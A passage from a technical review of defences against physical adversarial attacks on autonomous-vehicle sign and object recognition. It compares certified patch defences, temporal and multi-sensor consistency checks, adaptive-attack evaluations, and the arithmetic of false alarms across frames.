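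In symbols, let x be a clean picture with the correct label y, let D be the defended model, and let A(x) be all the pictures that an attacker can make from x by replacing the pixels inside one permitted patch. The guarantee for x is

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

The guarantee covers one picture and one limit on the patch's size and shape, and it requires every pixel outside the patch to stay unchanged. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that the check for this guarantee works only on pictures whose correct label is known. A developer can run it on a labelled test set and report the share of pictures that pass, called the certified accuracy. A car cannot run it on the sign ahead, because the sign's correct label is not known. A picture that fails the check may still resist the attack, but the defence offers no proof that it will.

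### Recovering the label or raising an alarm

Certified recovery guarantees that the defence returns the right label despite any permitted patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines it as raising a warning whenever a permitted patch changes the model's answer, without having to find the right answer.

Detection is easier to prove. The defence hides part of the picture with a mask, has the model classify the result, and repeats this with masks in other positions. The masks are large enough and close enough together that, wherever a permitted patch appears, at least one mask covers it completely. If the model classifies any masked picture differently from the unmasked one, the defence raises a warning.

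Suppose a model answers "stop" for a clean picture of a stop sign, both unmasked and under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the unmasked answer to "speed limit 45". With the mask that hides the patch, the picture is the same as it was under that mask before the attack, so the model still answers "stop". Because the two answers differ, the defence is certain to give a warning.

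Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can trigger such warnings and leave the system without an answer, which is a serious problem in a car with no human driver. Even then, the car can respond to the warning by driving cautiously, which it would have no reason to do if it accepted a false speed limit.

### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery and always returns an answer. It changes only the pictures, so it works with any image classifier:

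1. It applies each mask in turn and has the model classify every masked picture. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one, leaves it in place and adds every other mask in turn. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no mask passes this second test, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

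For example, 35 of 36 masks might leave part of a patch visible, so the model labels the image "speed limit 45". The last mask hides the patch, and the model labels the image "stop". A majority vote would return the wrong label. PatchCleanser keeps the last mask in place and adds the other 35 one at a time. If the label is "stop" every time, PatchCleanser returns "stop".

The proof applies to any clean picture that the model classifies correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a permitted patch, and let M be a mask that hides it. With M in place, alone or with any second mask, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so the model's answer is correct. PatchCleanser can then return an answer in only three ways:

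- All the answers agree in the first round. The answer under M is correct, so the shared answer is correct.
- A mask passes the second round. One of the masks added to it is M, which makes the answer correct. All the answers agree, so the returned answer is correct too.
- No mask passes, and PatchCleanser returns the most common answer. If that answer were wrong, M would have disagreed with it in the first round. M would then have passed the second round, because every pair that includes M gives the correct answer. PatchCleanser would have stopped there, so the most common answer must be correct.

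A certified defence guarantees that no attack within a specified class can succeed on a certified picture, whatever the patch's pattern and even if the attacker knows how the defence works and adapts to it.

### What 36 masks cost

PatchCleanser normally uses 36 masks, arranged in a six-by-six grid of positions. Each mask has to be wider than the patch, or a patch could fall between two positions without either mask hiding all of it. *PatchCURE* (2023) restates the rule that a mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, where p is the width of the patch and s is the step from one mask to the next. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the area is 32 pixels wide. Six positions require a step of 33 pixels, so each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides 8% of the picture.

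Certifying one picture takes 666 predictions, 36 with single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with distinct pairs of masks. Classifying a picture usually takes fewer. It takes 36 if the first-round predictions all agree, and 36 + 35 = 71 in the stop sign example.

PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in that time. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video, or dividing the masks among several graphics cards.

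PatchCleanser's results were a large advance in 2021. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, it had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for the best earlier certified defence. The same classifier without a defence was 84.8% accurate, so PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than one point. On a subset of ImageNet with only ten classes, its certified accuracy was 96.4%.

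### What newer certificates add

A recovery defence returns the right label but gives no systematic warning of an attack, while a detection defence gives a warning but cannot restore the label. CrossCert combines two recovery defences and compares their results. For some pictures, it can prove that no permitted patch can make the label wrong or trigger a warning, a guarantee called unwavering certification. CrossCert gave this guarantee for up to 44.68% of ImageNet pictures, though its certified accuracy for detection was slightly below that of the best existing method.

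*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) introduces HiCert, which extends certified detection to pictures whose masked versions get different or wrong labels. Earlier masking methods could not certify these pictures. This could matter for road signs, where one mask may hide a digit. HiCert guarantees a warning but not a correct label. It is also too slow for live video, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

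A newer defence, MRCert, addresses the problem of certifying a label when the only picture available, such as one from a car's camera, may already contain a patch. If it does, PatchCleanser may recover the right label but cannot certify it, because the mask that hides the patch changes the model's answer and a certificate requires all the answers to agree.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every incoming picture is either clean or contains one permitted patch. A patched picture is one patch away from the clean original, since putting the original pixels back would undo the attack. So if no further patch could change the answer, it must match the answer for the clean original. MRCert tests this with up to four masks at once. It first checks whether the picture looks clean. If not, it searches for one mask under which the answer stays the same whichever three further masks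 it adds.

The table gives results on clean ImageNet pictures for patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The last column is the share of pictures for which the proof guarantees that every patched version would also get the right label and a certificate.

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Patched versions certified too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting defence from CrossCert | 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
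| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting defence from CrossCert | 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

PatchCURE applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks, but can apply them to a partly processed version of the picture. The voting defence has the model classify many small pieces of the picture and returns the most common answer. If a patch can touch at most 20 of 100 pieces, it can move at most 20 votes from the right label to a wrong one. That cuts the right label's lead by 40, so a lead of more than 40 votes is safe. Because each vote is based on only a small piece, accuracy is lower even on clean pictures.

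MRCert's stronger certificate reduces its certified accuracy somewhat, and more so for larger patches. Zhou and colleagues also tried real patches on 500 ImageNet pictures. Among the pictures whose 16-pixel patch had misled the undefended model, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. Counting right labels with or without a certificate, PatchCURE did slightly better, with 67.6% of all 500 pictures compared with MRCert's 62.4%.

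MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. That is no slower than several earlier methods, but far too slow to certify every frame from a car's camera.

### When light falls outside the proof

All these proofs assume that the attacker changes only a limited region. A flickering lamp changes nearly every row of a sign, so masks that covered all the altered pixels would hide the whole sign. A projected infrared pattern can also cover the whole sign.

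Light can also fall in several places at once. To handle two patches, PatchCleanser has to apply masks in pairs, and its proof requires the classifier to be correct under every set of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 58,905 sets of four different ones. Xiang and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet pictures and certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

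Unusual shapes are less of an obstacle. Xiang and colleagues also certified pictures against any rectangle covering up to 1% of the area, including a band two rows high across the full width. This required masks of six shapes, and the certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square patch alone. This guarantee might cover a single, very short laser pulse into the lens in bright sunshine. It would not cover several pulses in one frame, or a pulse that made the camera adjust its exposure, because that would change pixels everywhere.

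The defender also has to choose the maximum size in advance. A very large sticker on a sign would attract attention, which gives the defender some basis for a limit. But Sato and colleagues note that an attacker can enlarge an infrared spot without making it more noticeable to people.

A certificate also covers only the model it was calculated for. PatchCleanser protects a classifier that gives one label per picture, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give several labels. Neither protects the detector that finds the sign in a street scene. If an attack shifts the detector's box, the classifier receives a different crop, and the change is no longer confined to a patch.

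### False certificates on road signs

An infrared laser spot is the light attack that most resembles a patch, so Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser against it. They simulated 20 attacks on classifiers trained on three collections of road signs, with spots about 10 pixels wide on pictures 60 pixels wide. They first set PatchCleanser's maximum patch width to 9 pixels, which matched its original 2% setting but was slightly too small for the spot, and then to 12 pixels, which was large enough.

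A certificate counted as false when the classifier gave the masked pictures the same wrong label. The table averages the results over two stop sign classifiers and two speed limit classifiers.

| Result | Clean, 9 pixels | Attacked, 9 pixels | Clean, 12 pixels | Attacked, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without PatchCleanser | 95% | 29% | 95% | 29% |
| Correct with PatchCleanser | 82% | 4% | 66% | 4% |
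| Correct and certified | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but certified | 13% | 54% | 29% | 71% |

The paper's headline figure is that PatchCleanser issued false certificates in at least 33.5% of cases. This is the average of the rate on clean pictures, which no laser had touched (13%), and the rate on attacked pictures (54%). At the 12-pixel setting, the average was 50% and the rate on attacked pictures was 71%.

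The defence assumes that a model still recognises a clean picture after masks hide parts of it. This usually holds for ImageNet, where a dog remains recognisable with one leg hidden. The assumption failed on road signs, where a mask can hide the digit or letters that distinguish one sign from another. In one example, the model gave a masked stop sign the same wrong label, "yield", under all 36 second masks.

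In one case, PatchCleanser's masks caused the errors by themselves. One of the stop sign classifiers was right in all 20 attacks with the small spot when it had no defence, but wrong in all 20 with PatchCleanser. At the 12-pixel setting, PatchCleanser also certified all 20 wrong answers.

This is consistent with PatchCleanser's proof, which requires the correct answer under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues check that condition against the known label, so a wrong answer can never pass their procedure. A car has no label to check against, so it could check only whether the answers agree. Sato and colleagues showed that, on road signs, agreement alone is not a safe substitute for checking the label.

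MRCert would not solve this problem. Its certificate shows that the model's answer matches its answer for the clean picture, which Zhou and colleagues assume is right. If the model consistently misreads a clean sign, MRCert can certify the error. It also requires the model's answers to agree with more masks applied at once, which would hide more of the sign.

The test was small and used simulated spots. The percentages for clean pictures all match fractions of 14, which suggests that each classifier was tested on only about 14 pictures. Sato and colleagues also reused the classifiers from their attack tests, whereas Xiang and colleagues had trained theirs on pictures with large areas hidden. Similar training might make a sign classifier more reliable under masks, and would be worth testing before ruling out the method for signs with distinctive shapes or colours.

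### Larger masks hide the sign

A defender who does not know how large a spot will be could deliberately overestimate its size. On ImageNet, assuming a patch with four times its real area hardly reduced PatchCleanser's clean accuracy, though the certified accuracy fell gradually. The next table shows how the results change as the actual patches grow, with 36 masks on pictures 224 pixels wide. The mask areas follow from the rule for mask width.

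| Patch width | Patch area | Area of one mask | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 8% | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 16% | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 34% | 65% | 20.5% |

Road signs are harder to defend with masks. In the test by Sato and colleagues, the 12-pixel setting requires masks 20 pixels wide, a third of the picture's width. In their outdoor experiments, the laser spot covered up to 17% of the sign. That spot would be about 28 pixels wide in the same picture and would require masks 33 pixels wide. Two such masks could hide 60% of the sign.

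With more masks, each one could be smaller. A mask no wider than the 12-pixel patch would have to be placed at every possible position, which means 2,401 masks instead of 36, and about 2.9 million pairs instead of 630.

Even with unlimited computing power, PatchCleanser cannot certify both a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign if they are identical except for the first digit and a mask covers that digit. Both signs then produce the same masked picture, so the model must give both the same answer, and at least one answer is wrong. If the permitted patch is large enough to replace the whole digit, an attacker can turn a picture of one sign into an ordinary picture of the other, and no defence that uses only that picture can distinguish it from a picture of the genuine sign.

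## Can later frames, other sensors and maps expose a false reading?

A car records a sign many times as it approaches, and it may also have other cameras, a lidar and a map. An attack that causes a false reading in one frame from one camera may not affect the other sources, and a disagreement between that reading and the others can expose the attack.

### Measuring how much the readings vary

A real sign doesn't change as the car drives towards it, so readings that keep changing are a warning. Guo and colleagues tested GhostStripe against a detector that measures this variation as entropy. The formula is the one that Jedi applies to pixel brightness, but p is now the share of the last 45 frames with each label. At 30 frames a second, 45 frames last 1.5 seconds. Some invented examples:

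| Labels in the window | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 45 "stop" | 0 bits |
| 36 "stop", 9 "yield" | 0.72 bits |
| 15 "stop", 15 "yield", 15 "no entry" | 1.58 bits |
| 45 "priority road" | 0 bits |

If the real sign is a stop sign, 45 readings of "priority road" are more dangerous than a mixture of labels, yet they have the same entropy as 45 correct readings. The formula measures only whether the labels agree, so it can't detect a false reading that never changes. This is why GhostStripe keeps its stripes steady on the sign.

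Classifiers make mistakes even without an attack, so the alarm threshold has to be above zero. Guo and colleagues set it by simulating sequences of attack-free readings, based on the classifier's results on a public collection of German traffic signs. They counted an attack as undetected only if every 45-frame window stayed below the threshold.

| GhostStripe version | False detection rate | Trials with no alarm |
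|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Below 0.2% | 73.3% |
| Targeted | 5.3% | 30.3% |
| Targeted | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| Untargeted | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| Untargeted | 1% | 27.8% |
| Untargeted | 15% | 4% |

The check caught almost all of the cruder attacks, which did not stabilise the stripes. Against GhostStripe, it works well only at thresholds that would cause constant false alarms. The table counts every trial without an alarm, even if the car would not have settled on the wrong sign. The false detection rates come from simulated readings, and a dirty or half-hidden sign on a real road could cause misreadings in many frames in a row.

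A faster car also gives the detector less time. In the road tests, the car drove at about 10 km/h through the 22 metres in which the whole sign was in view. That gives the detector about 190 overlapping windows, any of which can raise the alarm. At 50 km/h it would get only three or four windows, and the car would have travelled 21 metres before the first was complete. A car that stores signs might have stored the wrong one by then.

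A rule that looks for sudden changes can respond faster. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing between frames. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives a case study of Hudson, a defence for driving software that uses a large language model. The car read a stop sign correctly in three frames, and from the fourth frame the attacker changed the label to a speed limit. Hudson flagged the change as implausible, and the car slowed and prepared to stop.

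Later frames can expose a false reading only if the car reads the sign correctly in some frames, and the car still has to work out which reading is right. GhostStripe is weakest at a distance, so an attacked car may read the sign correctly at first and wrongly later. The spinning infrared display is weakest close up, so the order may be reversed. A rule that always trusts the first reading, or always the last, would fail against one of these attacks.

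### Checking the label against the movement

Other defences compare an object's label with the way it moves. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard to detect attacks that make software mistake one kind of object for another. If a car's software takes the vehicle ahead for a pedestrian, for example, the car might brake hard on a motorway. PercepGuard ignores the pixels and uses only the boxes that the detector draws around an object:

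1. It takes the position, height and width of the box in each new frame.
2. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, updates its summary with the new box.
3. A final layer converts the summary into a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian".
4. If this class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

The box around a pedestrian is usually tall and narrow, and it moves towards the edge of the picture as the car passes. The box around a vehicle ahead is wider and tends to stay near the centre. A patch often changes the label without changing the box's shape or movement.

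PercepGuard's accuracy levelled off after about five frames. Those frames covered about a second of movement, because the videos had only five frames a second. Man and colleagues equate five frames with 0.17 seconds, which assumes 30 frames a second.

On real driving videos with simulated patches, PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of attacks by people who did not know about it, with a false positive rate of 5%. Adaptive attackers, who tried to distort the boxes as well as the label, cut the detection rate to 85.7% for the largest patches. A second version of PercepGuard also used the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to it. A "pedestrian" who stays directly in front of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour, for example, is almost certainly a vehicle. This version caught 99.4% of adaptive attacks, but the test used simulated drives, so the result is not strictly comparable with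 the 85.7%.

The car's own speed helped PercepGuard more than the lidar's measurement of relative speed. PercepGuard still caught 97.9% of attacks when the attacker could also falsify the lidar measurement, but 85.3% when the attacker could falsify the car's speed sensor instead. The change in a box's size already shows roughly how fast an object is approaching, but the boxes can't supply the car's own speed.

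In tests with real vehicles, a monitor or projector displayed adversarial patterns and ordinary pictures on the back of a truck. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at only 2 miles an hour, which is also a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

Other groups have had mixed results with PercepGuard. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured a similar detection rate of 95.9%, but a false positive rate of 23.3%. PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), it scored 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

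PercepGuard does much worse outside its intended task. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which an attack shifted the bounding boxes slightly without changing any labels. *FlyTrap* (2025) tests an attack on cameras that follow a moving target and reports that PercepGuard's average detection rate was 2.8%, below its false positive rate on ordinary scenes.

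### Adding size, texture and surroundings

Yu and colleagues' defence, PhySense, uses more kinds of evidence. It first estimates each object's size and motion in three dimensions from the camera's pictures, and compares the texture of several small areas of the object's surface with the textures typical of each class. It then analyses how the object behaves, such as whether it changes lanes, and how it interacts with others, such as when a vehicle gives way to a cyclist.

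PhySense links interacting objects in a graph and searches for the set of labels that best fits all the evidence. It learns from examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence for each class. If its label for an object differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests its own instead.

On three collections of driving scenes, PhySense detected over 99% of the objects that an attack had caused the detector to misclassify, and gave the right label for over 98%. Its false positive rate was between zero and about 5%. Many of its errors confused cars with trucks, which a driving system would treat in much the same way. Without size as evidence, the share of correct labels fell from 98.3% to 70.2%, and without any one of the other kinds of evidence it fell to between 83% and 89%.

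Yu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. At most 12.0% of the patterns they designed got past PhySense even once, because a pattern had to produce the same wrong label in two very different systems as the scene changed. For road tests, they recorded printed, displayed and projected attacks with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. PhySense did slightly worse on these recordings than on the collected scenes because passing objects sometimes blocked the view. The researchers ran their own detector on the recordings and did not test Tesla's software.

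*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) instead checks whether an object's parts match its label. The paper reports that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

### Why signs are harder to check

These results do not carry over to road signs. PhySense was tested on vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. PercepGuard's simulated drives included signs, but grouped them into a single class. PercepGuard caught every picture of a stop sign on the back of the truck because the picture moved along the road, while real signs stay still. But a stop sign and a speed limit sign at the same spot would produce the same sequence of boxes, so PercepGuard cannot tell which one the car is passing.

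A sign's outline is more useful. Man and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gürel and colleagues that checks a sign's label against its colour, text and shape, so that a sign labelled "stop", for example, has to be an octagon. A "priority road" sign is a diamond, so a shape check should expose GhostStripe's main targeted attack if software can still trace the sign's edge through the stripes. A shape check would not help with a 30 km/h sign misread as 80, since both signs are round.

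Researchers have also used context to detect objects that are not there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues showed that driver-assistance systems could mistake projected or briefly displayed pictures for real people and signs. They proposed GhostBusters, a committee of four small neural networks that examine an object's light, surface, context and depth. It is unrelated to GhostBuster, the later defence that removes stripes. A stop sign under a flickering lamp is a solid object in a sensible place, so most of the evidence GhostBusters uses would look normal.

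### A second camera

A second camera can check the printed symbol itself. Guo and colleagues say that GhostStripe, which targets one camera, usually doesn't work on others with different specifications.

Even two identical cameras could differ enough to expose a false reading if they started their frames at different times. If one starts 10 milliseconds after the other and both have a row readout time of 30 microseconds, a flash of light appears 333 rows higher in the second picture than in the first. For a sign 300 rows high, the stripes designed for the first camera would miss the sign in the second picture. Other parts of the flicker might still fall on it, but they would be unlikely to produce the same wrong reading. An attacker might learn a fixed delay, so varying it would be safer.

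The car benefits from this only if it routinely compares the cameras. For traffic lights, Apollo gives priority to a telephoto camera and uses a wide-angle one as a backup. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker can then concentrate on the main camera. A telephoto lens also makes GhostStripe more effective because the sign covers more rows of the image.

Two cameras of the same type share many weaknesses. A sticker looks the same to both, and so does an infrared spot if neither filters out infrared. But a narrow laser beam aimed at one lens would not affect the other camera's picture. A good pair would therefore differ in position, timing and sensitivity to infrared.

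Software can also learn what normal agreement looks like. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a model that checks images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments for inconsistencies between cameras or over time.

### Moving to get a better view

A robot can get a different view by moving. This can expose a false reading because attackers usually design a patch to work on average over many viewpoints, so the patch may fail from some of them. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Rein-EAD, a system that moves the camera to get such views. One model updates its estimate of the scene with each new picture, and another selects where the camera should go next.

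Rein-EAD learns by trial and error to plan its movements several steps ahead. An earlier version chose each movement for its immediate benefit and often returned to places it had already seen. Rein-EAD's training rewards movements that reduce both the prediction's error and its uncertainty. Yang and colleagues report that it cut attack success rates by 95% across tasks that included face recognition and object detection for driving.

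The attacks were patches and specially shaped objects, not flickering or infrared light. A car also has little freedom to move. If it shifts one metre sideways in its lane when a sign is 20 metres ahead, its view of the sign changes by only about 3 degrees. The method better suits a drone, an indoor robot or a security camera that can turn to look at something again. A confident false reading could also be a problem, because there may be little uncertainty for the system to reduce.

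### Lidar, thermal cameras, stereo and maps

Other sources of information can confirm some facts about a scene but not others:

| Source | What it can confirm | What it usually cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A solid object's presence, distance and size | The symbol on a sign |
| Thermal camera | The presence of people and running engines | The symbol on a sign |
| Stereo cameras | Distance and rough shape | Whether the classifier read the symbol correctly |
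| Map | Which sign ought to be there | A temporary or recently changed sign |

Lidar is most useful when an attack hides an object. PercepGuard cannot check an object that has no bounding box, so Man and colleagues suggest using lidar for such objects. Lidar can also show that a projected pedestrian is a flat patch of road or wall.

Lidar is much less useful for reading a sign, because the printed symbol is as flat as its background. Even the sign's outline is hard to make out from far away. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land 11 centimetres apart at 32 metres, so only about seven fit across a sign 75 centimetres wide, which is probably too few to distinguish an octagon from a circle.

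An attacker can also deceive the lidar with false laser pulses. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes comparing the objects a lidar detects with those expected from earlier motion. It leaves attacks that last several frames to future work.

Combining a camera with LiDAR offers much less protection if a single object can mislead both. The adversarial traffic cone that Cao and colleagues designed for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* can do this because its shape affects both the camera's picture and the laser's reflections.

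Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths far longer than near infrared, so ordinary LEDs and near-infrared lasers should have little direct effect on them. They can confirm that a pedestrian is warm, but they usually can't read a sign, because its paint is close to the same temperature all over. They are also vulnerable to attacks that use heat sources, as a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026 showed.

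Stereo vision compares the pictures from two cameras side by side. The nearer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two:

distance = focal length in pixels × spacing between the cameras / shift in pixels

If two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and are 30 centimetres apart, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between their pictures. To measure this shift, software has to find the same point in both pictures, which is difficult when a pattern repeats. If stripes on the object are 5 pixels apart, the software may match one stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 20 pixels. The object then seems to be 15 metres away.

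The University of Florida's September 2026 press release, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, describes attacks based on this weakness. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi notes that such errors can also occur without an attacker, for example from the regular stripes of a fence.

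The team also developed a defence for conventional algorithms, a software change that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing the wrong distance. To defend AI systems, the team modified the models. The announcement gives no detection or error rates for either defence.

GhostStripe's stripes should not cause this error. They run horizontally, and stereo software searches for matches from left to right, so the pattern does not repeat along the line being searched.

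A detailed map is the only source in the table that can directly contradict a false reading of a sign, and light on the sign cannot change the map. If the map lists a stop sign where the camera reports "priority road", that is good reason to doubt the camera. But Guo and colleagues note that labelling every sign and keeping the map current is expensive. Some areas have no such map, and roadworks or special events can change the signs overnight. A map is therefore more reliable for confirming that a permanent sign exists than for ruling out a new one.

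### What should the car do when its sources disagree?

Camera frames, other sensors and maps can disagree even without an attack. Maps go out of date, rain scatters lidar pulses, and measurements taken at slightly different times do not line up. At 50 km/h, a stationary object's position relative to the car changes by 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. In their survey of robots and other physical AI systems, Li and colleagues list the fragility of combining sensors among the problems researchers have overlooked.

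False alarms also add up. If a car runs five independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 5%, at least one of them will raise a false alarm about 23% of the time. Requiring two alarms reduces this to about 2%, but misses any attack that only one check can detect. This matters for signs because often only the map or a second camera can check the symbol.

A simple majority vote has a similar weakness. If two unfiltered cameras misread a sign because of infrared light, they will outvote a filtered camera that reads it correctly. The car should give more weight to sources that the same attack is unlikely to affect.

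Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planning software rather than tell it to ignore the object, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car disregard a real pedestrian. Similarly, when a sign reading is in doubt, the planning software should receive both readings and the reason for the doubt, then choose a response that would be reasonable whichever reading is correct.

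As with a restored sign, a doubtful reading can justify driving more cautiously, but not less. If the map gives a limit of 50 km/h and the camera reads 30, the car should usually slow down, since there may be new roadworks. But caution can also cause harm. If the camera reports a stop sign on a motorway where the map has none, an emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision. Rampazzi also warns about sudden braking, which may be what the attacker wants. The car could slow gently while it gathers more evidence, and hand over to the driver or pull over only if the doubt persists.

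A car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake at about 3 metres per second squared to stop within 32 metres, the distance at which the whole sign first came into view in the GhostStripe tests. That is firm but manageable braking. If the car first waits for a full 45-frame window, it has 11 metres left and has to brake at almost 9 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. A car that detects a possible hidden stop sign should therefore start to slow down before it has confirmed whether the sign is there.

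## How well do laboratory results predict protection on the road?

Slowing down for every doubtful sign is practical only if a car's detector catches real attacks and rarely raises false alarms. Published detection rates come from attacks that the researchers chose, usually tested on a few signs with one or two cameras. On public roads, an attacker may use a different attack, and nearly every sign is clean.

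### Attackers who know the defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any published defence against adversarial examples had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all new ones had by 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, they chose 13 from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas. They bypassed all 13.

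One of the 13 defences made a network's internal signals jump when a picture changed very slightly. Common attacks search for harmful changes by following the slope of the model's error, and the jumps made that slope useless. With adversarial training added, the model reportedly classified 50.0% of a collection of small photographs correctly under attack. Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that worked despite the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had made the model's weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

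Another defence added random noise to each picture and raised an alarm if the model's scores changed in an unusual way. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The rate was 0% against an attack designed to evade it, so the defence flagged clean pictures more often than attacked ones.

One defence drew random samples for every classification, so its answer for the same picture could change. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unaltered picture, the model got it wrong 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, a car that classified 90 frames of a sign would misread four or five of them on average, even without an attack.

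The designers of nearly all 13 defences had run their own adaptive tests, but many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. No single attack worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test.

All these attacks changed the pixels of stored pictures, which gives an attacker far more freedom than a lamp that can only add bands of light. We therefore can't use the fall to 0.16% to predict how well a stripe detector would work. But it shows that a designer's own test may prove little, even when the designer calls it adaptive.

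In work on physical attacks, Zheng and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that adaptive attacks can "substantially bypass" existing patch defences. Defences that used complex or random models, or relied on properties common to all patches, resisted these attacks relatively well. The patterned outfits that almost entirely defeated two defences, Jedi and Segment and Complete, were also adaptive attacks.

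Few studies test the same defence against both attackers who know about it and attackers who do not, which is the only way to measure how much that knowledge helps. Man and colleagues did so for PercepGuard. With the largest patches, it missed at most 0.4% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it and 14.3% when the attacker did.

Physical tests are often easier than the digital tests in the same paper. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) used adaptive attacks on digital pictures, but its physical test used two existing sets of videos of people in clothes designed to fool undefended detectors. The new defence scored 100% on both sets, and adversarial training alone also did very well, so the videos were too easy to show much difference between the two defences.

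The paper calls this a weaker but more realistic test. That is reasonable for a defence that nobody outside the laboratory has seen, but once a manufacturer has sold thousands of cars with the defence, an attacker can buy a car and study how the defence works.

A defence can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. *IAP* (2025) introduced patches designed to be hard to see, made them for an undefended classifier, and then tested them against six patch defences. They succeeded every time against one defence, Segment and Complete, while the best of the other attacks tested succeeded only 11.6% of the time. Testing the defence on those other attacks alone would have made it look nearly safe.

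A certificate removes the need to guess what an attacker will try, but only for the images and kinds of change it covers.

### From one frame to one sign

GhostBuster, the stripe detector of Guo and colleagues, flagged 1.5% of clean road pictures. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 90 frames of a sign in three seconds. If each frame had an independent 1.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

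1 − (1 − 0.015)^90 = 1 − 0.257 = 0.743

or about 74%. A car that reacted to every flagged frame would react to three clean signs out of four.

Requiring several flags helps enormously if the errors really are independent. The chance that at least 5 of 10 particular frames are flagged is the sum, for k from 5 to 10, of

C(10, k) × 0.015^k × 0.985^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 10. The sum is about 1 in 5.6 million. There are 81 overlapping sets of ten successive frames in the 90, so the chance of a false alarm for the whole sign is below 1 in 68,000. The next table applies the same arithmetic to the infrared detectors of Zimmer and Sato and their colleagues.

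| Detector | False positives per frame | At least one flag in 90 frames | At least 5 flags in 10 given frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBuster, road pictures | 1.5% | 74% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Zimmer and colleagues, moving car | 3.4% | 96% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sato and colleagues, night | 6.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 3,900 |

The rule causes few missed attacks and little delay. At GhostBuster's detection rate of 95.9% per frame, fewer than five of ten attacked frames would be flagged only about once in a million times. Five frames take a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

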